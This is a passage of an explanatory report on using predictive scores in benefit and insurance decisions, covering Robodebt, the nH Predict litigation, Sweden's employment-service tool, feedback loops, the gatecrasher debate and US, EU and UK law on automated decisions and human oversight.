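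The Royal Commission's central finding, reported in July 2023 and quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". People were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The failure went well beyond the arithmetic, as the inquiry also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

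On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement, under which about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than all the debts it raised.

The warehouse worker's 60% comes from other people's claims, whereas the averages in Robodebt came from each person's own earnings. The 60% is therefore weaker evidence about her than the student's yearly income was about the student's earnings in any one fortnight.

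### nH Predict and care after hospital

The dispute over nH Predict, a model used in American health insurance, is about whether a forecast was used as a limit. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. After leaving hospital, some members go to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. The insurer pays only while the patient meets Medicare's criteria, so someone has to keep checking that they do.

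UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth does this checking for the group's plans. Its model compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the model draws on a database of about six million patients. The length-of-stay estimate is a duration rather than a rate, but it is also based on what happened to similar people.

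In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he was done with it, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

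The complaint is also the source of a widely repeated "90% error rate". It alleges that about 90% of patients who appealed won, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refused patients, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The 90% is therefore not an error rate for the model or for refusals in general.

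Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites reporting by the health news site STAT on internal naviHealth documents. The documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the model projected, and staff who missed it reportedly risked discipline.

A target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction would be very hard to meet honestly. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so managers presumably measured averages over many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 100 patients with an average predicted stay of 20 days, the model is right on average, and individual stays typically differ from the prediction by eight days. The average stay would then vary by about 0.8 days (8/√100), or 4%, by chance. A coordinator who let every patient stay as long as they needed would have an average within 1% of the prediction only about one time in five. The other coordinators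 could meet the target only by changing some patients' discharge dates.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case. According to the company, only these doctors refuse coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the model. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, similarly called the tool "a guide" in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

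But even on the company's own account, the model could influence the outcome. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although they make the final choice of date. A patient with a prediction of 15 days may therefore face a review, and possibly a referral to a doctor, a week or more before an equally ill patient with a prediction of 25. Even if every refusal reflected a doctor's genuine judgement, the forecast would still have affected who was refused and when.

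*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers how often insurers refused advance requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of these requests in 2019, according to press coverage of the report quoted in testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). Its refusal rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*). For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose ninefold.

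The timing fits the patients' account, since naviHealth began work for UnitedHealthcare's plans in July 2019. But the insurer acquired new reviewers and procedures at the same time as the model, so the rise can't be attributed to the model alone. The overall rate also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute hospitals, where, according to the company's evidence, naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. These refusals also come before care starts, whereas coordinators use the model's review dates during stays.

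No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the model works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators since November 2017, which should show whether the reported 1% target existed and, if so, how managers enforced it. The order postponed deciding whether the model makes coverage decisions.

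In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which defences the company may raise. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), one measure of the harm is the amount members overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets the trial-ready date at about 6 December 2027.

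### Reasons that don't match the decision

From 2020, Sweden's employment service used its prediction tool to help decide who could join Prepare and Match, a programme of training and guidance from outside providers. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) compared the agency's decision letters with how the system reached its results.

The agency combined the tool's estimate of a person's chance of finding a job with how long the person had been unemployed. It then used cut-offs to sort people into three groups: too near to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away. Caseworkers were told mainly to follow the result. To overrule a refusal, they had to contact a special working group, and some said in interviews that they were reluctant to try because the group rarely allowed exceptions. This may help explain why, in Rambjer's data, caseworkers seldom departed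 from recommendations against a programme.

Software wrote the reasons from a template, which the agency told caseworkers not to change. In a typical letter, the agency explained that it had used statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market", then named the four factors that had mattered most "in your case". People who were refused got written reasons only if they asked for them.

The first factor listed in every letter was how long the person had been unemployed. The others came from a method called LIME, which builds a simple approximation of a complex model around one person's case and ranks the factors by their weight in that approximation. The approximation may not match how the model actually works. The ranking also covered only the estimated chance of a job and left out the second half of the calculation.

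As a result, the letter could cite a factor that counted against the decision. Berman's example is a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding work. The system puts this person in the "too near" group because the unemployment is so recent. Their age lowered the estimate, which counts towards being further from the job market, yet the letter could list age as one of the reasons they were found too near.

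The letters also left out the cut-offs, which the agency adjusted partly to meet enrolment goals linked to its budget. Someone could therefore become "too far away from the job market" without any change in their own circumstances. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, give a formula for a simple version of this problem, in which an agency serves the highest-priority group first and works down until its places run out:

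chance of a place in the last group served = places left ÷ people in that group

With 300 places, 250 people in the top group and 200 in the next, 50 places are left for the second group, and each person in it has a 25% chance. If 30 more people join the top group, only 20 places are left and the chance falls to 10%. An honest letter to someone who missed out would have to say that there were too few places.

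Berman contrasts these letters with one from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about a disability payment. The agency told the claimant that they had worked 24 hours a week for over three months, which was more than half-time, so their payment would go down. The claimant could dispute the hours or argue that they didn't reflect any real improvement. A job-seeker whose letter lists only "your age" and "your city of residence" has no fact to dispute.

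The model's complexity explains only part of this. The agency could have mentioned the cut-offs whatever model it used. It had tested a simpler model that was right 74% of the time, against 68% for the one in use, so giving clearer reasons need not have reduced accuracy. Berman studied the first version of the programme, which the agency replaced in April 2023. He analysed the wording of the letters but did not ask job-seekers how they understood them.

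The agency has had the same trouble with letters that didn't involve prediction. Caseworkers who removed someone from the unemployment register had to choose one of eight preset reasons and could add a comment. The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings* (March 2025) found this unacceptable, because caseworkers couldn't write the full justification themselves and the result could be misleading.

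### How refusals come to confirm the score

When caseworkers follow a score, their decisions go into the records the agency uses to update the model, so the model learns partly from its own earlier recommendations.

Suppose the agency uses the 70% cut-off and receives 1,000 claims a year like the warehouse worker's. Before it introduced the model, caseworkers read every file and approved 600. In the first year with the model, the screen shows 60% for each claim, which is below the cut-off, along with a recommendation to refuse. Caseworkers have time to read half of the files, and they approve 60% of those, or 300. They accept the recommendation on the other 500 without reading the files. The agency records 300 approvals and 700 refusals, but not which refusals were made by someone who had read the file.

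The agency then re-estimates the model on that year's decisions, and the score for these claims falls to 30%. Refusing them now looks much safer, so in the second year caseworkers read only a quarter of the files and approve 60% of those, or 150 claims.

| | Score on screen | Files read in full | Approved | Decisions that match the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | 1,000 | 600 | – |
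| First year | 60% | 500 | 300 | 70% |
| Second year | 30% | 250 | 150 | 85% |

After the second year the score drops to 15%. Judged by the decisions officials made when they read every file, the recommendation to refuse would have been right for only 40% of these claims. Yet it seems to be getting more accurate, because it matched 70% of decisions and then 85%. The claimants are no different from before, but 450 people a year who would once have been approved are now refused.

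The fall stops if caseworkers keep reading half of the files whatever the score. They then approve 300 claims every year, and the score stays at 30%. This may be harder to detect than a falling score, because caseworkers approve 30% of the claims that score 30%, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

The cut-off also determines whether the loop raises or lowers the score. If the agency had set it at 50%, the screen would have recommended approval for the same claims. Caseworkers would have approved 300 of the 500 they read and all of the other 500, and the next score would have been 80%. So the same people could score 30% or 80% a year later, depending only on where the agency set the cut-off.

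Real loops would probably run more slowly than this invented one. If the agency trained on the two most recent years together, the score after the first year would be 45% instead of 30%. Appeals would also slow the loop if the agency trained on final decisions. If 30 of the 300 people who lost out in the first year appealed and won, the score would be 33%, a small correction because most of the 300 didn't appeal.

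Models that predict events can create the same loop. If an insurer stops paying at about the time a model expects a patient to leave, many patients will leave then, and their records will make the forecast look accurate. Blind reviews and a randomised control group partly protect the UK's model for Universal Credit advances from this.

### The case for following the score

The main argument for giving a score more weight is that officials left to themselves treat similar people differently. The Swedish government gave consistency as one of its aims when it ordered the employment service's tool in 2019. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, state the underlying principle that a system should treat relevantly similar cases alike and avoid the unpredictable "noise" in human decisions.

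There is good evidence that decisions vary with the official who makes them. The strongest is GAO's finding of a 46-point gap between generous and strict disability judges. Claimants can't choose their official, and usually can't find out that another one would have decided differently. A score at least gives every caseworker the same starting point. Most Swedish caseworkers also predicted less accurately than their tool.

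Whether more consistency means fewer mistakes depends on why officials differ. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claimants with the same score qualify, and a lenient official approves 830 of them and a strict one 370. A rule that approves everyone with that score makes 400 mistakes. If both officials are good at recognising the strongest claims, each makes only 230 mistakes, the lenient one by approving too many and the strict one by refusing too many. If both choose at random, they make 434 and 526, or 480 on average. The rule is therefore better than arbitrary discretion but worse than skilled, uneven discretion. GAO's 46-point gap doesn't show whether the judges' discretion was skilled or arbitrary.

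Consistency also depends on which facts count as relevant. Two women with the same age, diagnosis and work history get the same score, even if only one has a specialist's letter that meets the legal test. Giving them the same decision because their scores match would treat them unequally under the law. Robodebt likewise treated different cases alike when it applied the same averaging method to people with steady and irregular earnings.

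The argument is strongest for rationed services, where the agency has to rank people anyway and a caseworker's preferences are a poor way to do it. For entitlements, a score can help expose unequal treatment without deciding any claims. If two caseworkers receive similar claims with the same score and one approves far more of them, a supervisor knows to compare their files.

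## May a claim lawfully and fairly be decided on the record of similar claims?

If an agency refuses everyone who scores below 70%, the warehouse worker, who scored 60%, can complain that it has judged her on other people's claims. Philosophers have argued about such complaints since the 1970s, mostly using examples from court trials. The law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom partly supports the complaint. None of the three bans such scores outright, and in all three it is somewhat unclear how the law treats a caseworker who sees a score and nearly always agrees with it.

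### The argument from individual entitlement

In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether someone is entitled to a benefit depends on facts about that person.
2. A predicted rate describes what happened to other people.
3. So a predicted rate cannot establish whether someone is entitled.

The first premise restates benefit law. The second is also true, although the model uses facts about the warehouse worker to choose the other people.

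Other people's results can be evidence about the claimant, just as a doctor in Bradford Hill's example learns from earlier patients, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument has to be the narrower one that the rate for similar claims is some evidence about her, but the wrong kind to settle her claim alone. Anyone who argues this has to explain why it is the wrong kind, because a very high or very low rate can be more reliable than many witnesses.

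### The gatecrasher

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard test case in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, and their only evidence is those two numbers. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not. He should therefore lose on the arithmetic, and so should every other spectator. The organisers could then collect from all 1,000 people, including the 499 who paid.

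Most people think he shouldn't lose the case. Many still think so if only ten people paid and the chance that he didn't pay is 99%. Yet they would accept the word of a steward who saw him climb the fence, even if stewards are wrong one time in ten.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that good evidence has a causal connection to the fact in dispute. The steward reports a man on the fence because the man was there, but his climbing the fence doesn't explain why most of the crowd didn't pay. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made a related proposal, calling evidence "sensitive" if it would probably have been different had the fact been different. They also pointed out that if a court relies on evidence that isn't sensitive, people have less reason to pay, because the court would hold them liable whether or not they did.

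The worker's 60% falls between the steward and the attendance figures. If she had no back condition, her form would show no diagnosis and her score would be different. But the score would be the same whether she could stand for five minutes or five hours, because the model has no information about that. If her entitlement depends on how long she can stand, the score is no better on that point than the attendance figures. A specialist's letter that records an examination is sensitive to how long she can stand, and a model that read the letter would be too.

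The organisers have to prove their case against the spectator, while a benefit claimant usually has to prove her own. An agency can reasonably cite this difference to defend a refusal if the caseworker has read her evidence and found it too weak. It is a poor defence if the caseworker has not read her letter, because she did offer proof. It also fails when an agency reclaims money, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the agency is then asserting a debt.

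### All evidence is partly general

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that purely individual evidence doesn't exist. We believe the steward because of what we know about eyesight and honesty in general. Likewise, when a scan shows a narrowed spinal canal, the specialist infers that standing will be painful partly because it was for earlier patients. An objection to all generalising would therefore apply to the specialist's letter as well as the score.

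Schauer is right about this, but the letter and the score still depend on different facts. His point changes what it can mean to treat someone as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that it can't mean avoiding generalisations. He examined a view on which it means using all the relevant information reasonably available. On this view, a caseworker wrongs the worker by leaving her letter unread, but not by looking at the 60% figure.

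Benjamin Eidelson has defended a different account, based on respect for people's ability to direct their own lives. On his view, a decision-maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices a person has made and shouldn't treat their future choices as fixed by the group they belong to. This concern applies most to scores that predict choices, such as a fraud score, which predicts dishonesty, or a job-seeker score, which may partly predict how hard someone will look for work. It hardly applies to the worker's claim, because whether a back condition is disabling isn't a choice.

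### When a rule makes fewer mistakes

A defender of scores can also argue that individual attention is worth having only if it leads to better decisions. If a rule makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers who read every file, requiring caseworkers to decide instead seems to wrong more people through mistaken decisions in order to avoid the wrong of deciding claims without individual attention.

An invented example shows what this argument leaves out. Of 1,000 claimants with very low scores, only 50 are entitled to the benefit. The agency can refuse all 1,000 on the score alone, or it can have caseworkers read every file. The caseworkers would wrongly refuse 8% of the entitled claimants and wrongly approve 8% of the others.

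| | Entitled people refused | Others approved | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone on the score | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Read every file | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The rule results in fewer mistakes, but it means refusing every entitled person in the group. Reading the files is the better policy if one wrong refusal is worse than about 1.7 wrong awards (76 ÷ 46). That condition seems easy to meet for a benefit that people live on, although wrong awards also do harm, since they cost public money and the agency may later demand repayment.

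Time is a more serious problem. At 35 minutes a file, reading all 1,000 takes about 583 hours and saves 46 entitled people from refusal, or nearly 13 hours for each. An agency with a backlog might help more people by spending those hours elsewhere. That is a good reason to use a quicker check, such as a phone call or a search for one decisive document. It doesn't justify making no check, because a person who meets the criteria has a right to the money even if finding her takes hours.

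The same people may also lose each time. A claimant whose form looks weak this year will probably look weak next year, and to any other agency with a similar model. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) addresses this repeated harm to people who don't fit a rule through no fault of their own. It proposes a right that requires the decision-maker not to presume that the rule suits the person, and to take more care the more harm the decision could do, though it doesn't guarantee anyone an exception.

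The decision-maker first considers how harmful each possible outcome would be. They then ask how much the rule takes into account about this person, which the paper calls individualization, and how certain its prediction is. Refusing the warehouse worker because of her score would fail all three tests. The refusal could leave her without an income, the model uses only four facts and leaves out the letter, and 60% is close to chance. Using the same score to decide whether an examiner opens her file on Monday or Thursday would probably pass, because a short delay does much less harm.

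A simple rule can fail in the same way without any statistical model. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is for people with no income, and the agency that pays it automatically checked applicants' bank accounts. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money that belonged to someone else. Deposits are often income, but money borrowed to buy food is not. In January 2025 the High Court declared the regulations behind the checks unconstitutional. As of August 2026, the government's appeal was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal.

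The argument from entitlement therefore rules out refusing a claim on the score alone, but it does not rule out using the score to order a queue or prompt a second look. The argument is even weaker for rationed services such as training places.

### What a general rule may settle in the United States

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) distinguished questions that a rule can answer from those that need evidence about the claimant. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. A judge found that she could still do "light work". She was 52, with limited education and a history of unskilled jobs. The judge looked up these facts in a published table, known as the grid. According to the table, enough suitable jobs existed in the national economy, so the judge refused her claim.

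Before 1978, a vocational expert usually testified about the jobs at each hearing, and critics complained that experts treated similar claimants differently. The government introduced the grid to make decisions quicker and more uniform. An appeal court objected that officials should have named specific jobs Campbell could do, so that she could dispute them.

The Supreme Court upheld the grid by separating two questions. A judge must use evidence from a hearing to decide what each claimant can do, but the agency may settle what jobs exist once, by regulation, because the answer is the same for everyone. The Court also relied on the grid's own exceptions. Judges may use a rule only if it describes the claimant accurately, and they must not apply the age bands "mechanically in a borderline situation". That could help the warehouse worker, who is 54, because the next band starts at 55.

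*Heckler* gives little support to refusing the claimant on a 60% score. The score estimates the result of the whole claim, including questions the Court left to the hearing, such as how long she can stand and how much she can lift. Each rule in the grid also lists the facts it depends on, so Campbell could at least have argued that she wasn't fit for light work. The agency adopted the grid through public rulemaking, while a score summarises old decisions, some of them wrong.

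Campbell's case shows how much a sound general rule depends on the personal facts. She told the judge several times that she couldn't lift things, but he didn't ask her more about it. One doctor had reported that she could lift only up to 10 pounds, and light work can involve lifting 20. Justice Brennan agreed with the Court about the grid but criticised the judge for not asking more. Justice Marshall would have sent the case back. The agency later found Campbell disabled from January 1981, after considering severe emotional problems that the first judge hadn't explored. Brennan thought those problems could have changed the first result, although the later finding doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, because it covers a later period.

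### The right to a hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution required New York to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. Recipients must be able to speak for themselves and challenge the evidence against them, and the decision must rest only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability payments first and hold the full hearing afterwards.

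Under *Mathews*, base rates also help determine how much procedure claimants get, though not whether their claims succeed. The Court looked at the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". If written medical reports lead to the right answer for most people, the Constitution may not require a hearing before benefits stop for anyone.

A state examiner who nearly always accepted a score at the first decision would probably not breach the Constitution, because Social Security law gives a refused claimant a fresh hearing later. The examiner could still breach the agency's own rules, which require a decision on the evidence in the file. A judge who did the same at the hearing would face a much stronger legal challenge, since *Goldberg* and the Social Security Act both require the decision to be based on the evidence presented there.

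The Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether people applying for a benefit have the same constitutional protection as people already receiving it, although several lower courts have held that they do. It is also unclear whether a judge may treat a score as one piece of evidence among others. The claimant would presumably need to be able to challenge the score, which is difficult if the agency won't explain how the model works.

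A later hearing also helps only those who ask for one, and many refused claimants never do.

### Medicare's individual-patient rule

Federal rules address the problem more directly for Medicare Advantage, the private plans at issue in the nH Predict litigation. Since January 2024, they have required plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer meet the coverage criteria.

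A reviewer who nearly always ended coverage on the predicted day, without reassessing anyone, would clearly break this rule. It is harder to judge one who reassessed each patient and nearly always reached the predicted date, because the rule doesn't set a maximum rate of agreement with the forecast. An inspector would have to read the files to see whether the reviewer's reasons came from the patient's condition or from the forecast.

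### Federal policy on high-impact AI

The main policy for federal agencies' own AI systems is a White House budget office memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people. AI that plays this role in decisions on benefit applications, continued eligibility or benefit fraud is presumed to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must give the reasons in writing.

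Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it and assess its effects. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and provide human oversight. When appropriate, it must also give people harmed by the system's use a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Pilot programs are exempt if they meet certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

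If a caseworker nearly always accepts the score, that is evidence that the score is a principal basis for the decisions, which would bring the safeguards into force, although the caseworker hasn't violated this policy. Under Vought's memorandum, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has since read the same words more narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the office advised agencies that an AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. On this reading, the safeguards usually don't apply to AI that assesses job applicants. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that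 a tool can have a big effect on the outcome and still not count as high-impact, and added that several agencies already reason this way in their public lists of AI systems.

The advice is about hiring, but a benefit agency could make the same argument. A caseworker who accepts scores without opening the files would fail even the narrow test, because they have not reviewed the claims independently. One who opens every file and almost always agrees with the score would pass, although the score may have shaped how they read the evidence. Whether the safeguards apply to that caseworker's decisions depends on which reading of "principal basis" prevails.

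Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some had complied, while others were late or had published no update. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some high-impact systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. The warehouse worker couldn't take an agency to court just for ignoring the policy, because the memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public.

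### When the score itself is the decision in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruling about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders, made it much riskier for an agency to rely on having a caseworker click to approve a decision as a way to avoid Article 22.

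*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. The company disclosed her credit score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, neither company would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

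The same reasoning could apply to a national body that scores job-seekers for local offices. If local caseworkers turned down almost everyone with a low score, producing the score would probably count as a decision. The relevant figure would be how often low scores led to refusal, which can be very different from how often caseworkers agreed with the scores overall. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behaved, so a benefit claimant would need evidence of how caseworkers behave.

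It is less clear whether the SCHUFA ruling applies when one agency both calculates the score and decides the claim. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, which suggests that the ruling should apply. But the court was also worried about a gap between two organisations, and no such gap exists if one agency holds all the information. Even without the ruling, a claimant could argue that the decision is solely automated because a caseworker who merely clicks "accept" contributes nothing. No fixed rate of agreement between caseworkers and the score determines when that argument succeeds.

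If Article 22 does apply, the agency may still use the score, provided national or EU law authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. They must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their views and challenge the result. The CJEU added that the safeguards must include appropriate statistical methods and steps to correct inaccuracies. In a disability claim like the warehouse worker's, the diagnosis is health data, so an automated decision that uses it also requires the claimant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

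The EU's AI Act will add duties for these systems whether or not a human is involved. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. There are exceptions for minor tasks such as preparing a file, but not for systems that profile people, and scoring people using their personal data counts as profiling. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

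Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require these people to disagree with the system at any particular rate, so a well-trained caseworker who is free to override the score might satisfy Article 14 while nearly always accepting it. It is doubtful whether a caseworker with four minutes per file would, because they would have little time to use that authority. The courts have not yet settled this.

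### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes scoring.

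Another part of the same section suggests that giving a human the chance to intervene isn't enough. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament could have used those words for benefit agencies but chose a more demanding test.

Passing the test matters less than it used to. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs that the reform removes the right to meaningful human involvement in all decisions that don't use "special category" data, such as health data. An agency can now automate those decisions if it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The government can also use regulations, with Parliament's approval, to define meaningful involvement more precisely.

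Disability claims are still subject to a stricter rule because they use health data. Without the claimant's explicit consent, an agency can automate a significant decision based on such data only on narrow grounds. The likely ground for a benefit claim is that the law requires or authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make many benefit decisions on the government's behalf, so the agency can at least argue that the law authorises automation.

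The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has drafted guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person has to assess each decision before it takes effect and take the relevant data into account. They also need the authority to change the result and the training to understand the system. Spot checking a sample of decisions doesn't count, because those left unchecked have no human involvement. The ICO's examples of solely automated decision-making include a system that uses profiling to decide whether someone gets a benefit and how much.

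The closest match to a caseworker who nearly always accepts the software's recommendation is a recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. Software marks job applicants red, amber or green, and a manager looks carefully at the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button and had been trained to review every score. The ICO also found that most of the employers it contacted believed they used software only to support decisions, while the evidence suggested that in practice the software was making them.

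The same would be true of a caseworker who has time to read only 10 of the day's 20 files and accepts the recommendation on the rest. Half of those claimants would get a human decision and half an automated one, even though every letter carried the same official's name.

In 2019, the ICO warned that the law might treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had really assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). A caseworker who reads every file and still agrees with the system 99% of the time could therefore pass the ICO's test, but such frequent agreement makes records of the caseworker's reasoning much more important.

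EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that its guidance was too narrow, because a person who relies only on the system's conclusion could remove a decision from the scope of the rules by pressing a button. The recruitment case study partly answers this objection, but it is the regulator's opinion and a court could disagree. The main guidance was still a draft when consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, expected a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions later that year.

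Keeping a human involved also doesn't free an agency from other legal duties. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that many decisions outside Article 22 still carry duties of review and transparency, some under rules specific to the public sector.

### Officials who bind themselves in advance

One of those public-sector rules is much older than data protection. When a law gives officials discretion, British courts don't let them "fetter" it by committing in advance to a fixed answer. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had bought a very large number of gas cylinders at about £20 each.

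The House of Lords allowed the policy. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry handling many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". A cut-off on a score could pass this test if caseworkers read new evidence and were free to act on it. They could lawfully follow the cut-off in 99 cases out of 100, but an instruction never to depart from it would be unlawful. A system that made departures practically impossible might also be unlawful, although this is largely untested in the courts.

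The rule about discretion fits a hardship grant or a training place better than the warehouse worker's claim, because the caseworker has no discretion to refuse her disability benefit if she meets the criteria. Her better legal argument would be that, by following the score and ignoring the letter, the caseworker disregarded relevant evidence and failed to decide what she is able to do, as the law requires.

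## How can an agency design and check its override procedure?

An agency has to decide when caseworkers see a score, what they must do to override it, and how the agency will check whether their overrides were right. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight of AI in public benefits, concludes that existing research doesn't settle which forms of oversight suit benefit decisions. An agency therefore has to borrow ideas from other fields and test them on its own claims.

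### Fast approvals without automatic refusals

Software can approve the clearest claims before a caseworker opens the file, and send the rest on without a recommendation. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, does something close to this. According to the department's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, its tool approves the eligibility of routine visitors, using rules that come partly from machine learning on earlier files. The tool never refuses anyone or recommends refusal. An officer still does the security checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding. IRCC reports that staff can assess routine visa files 87% faster this way.

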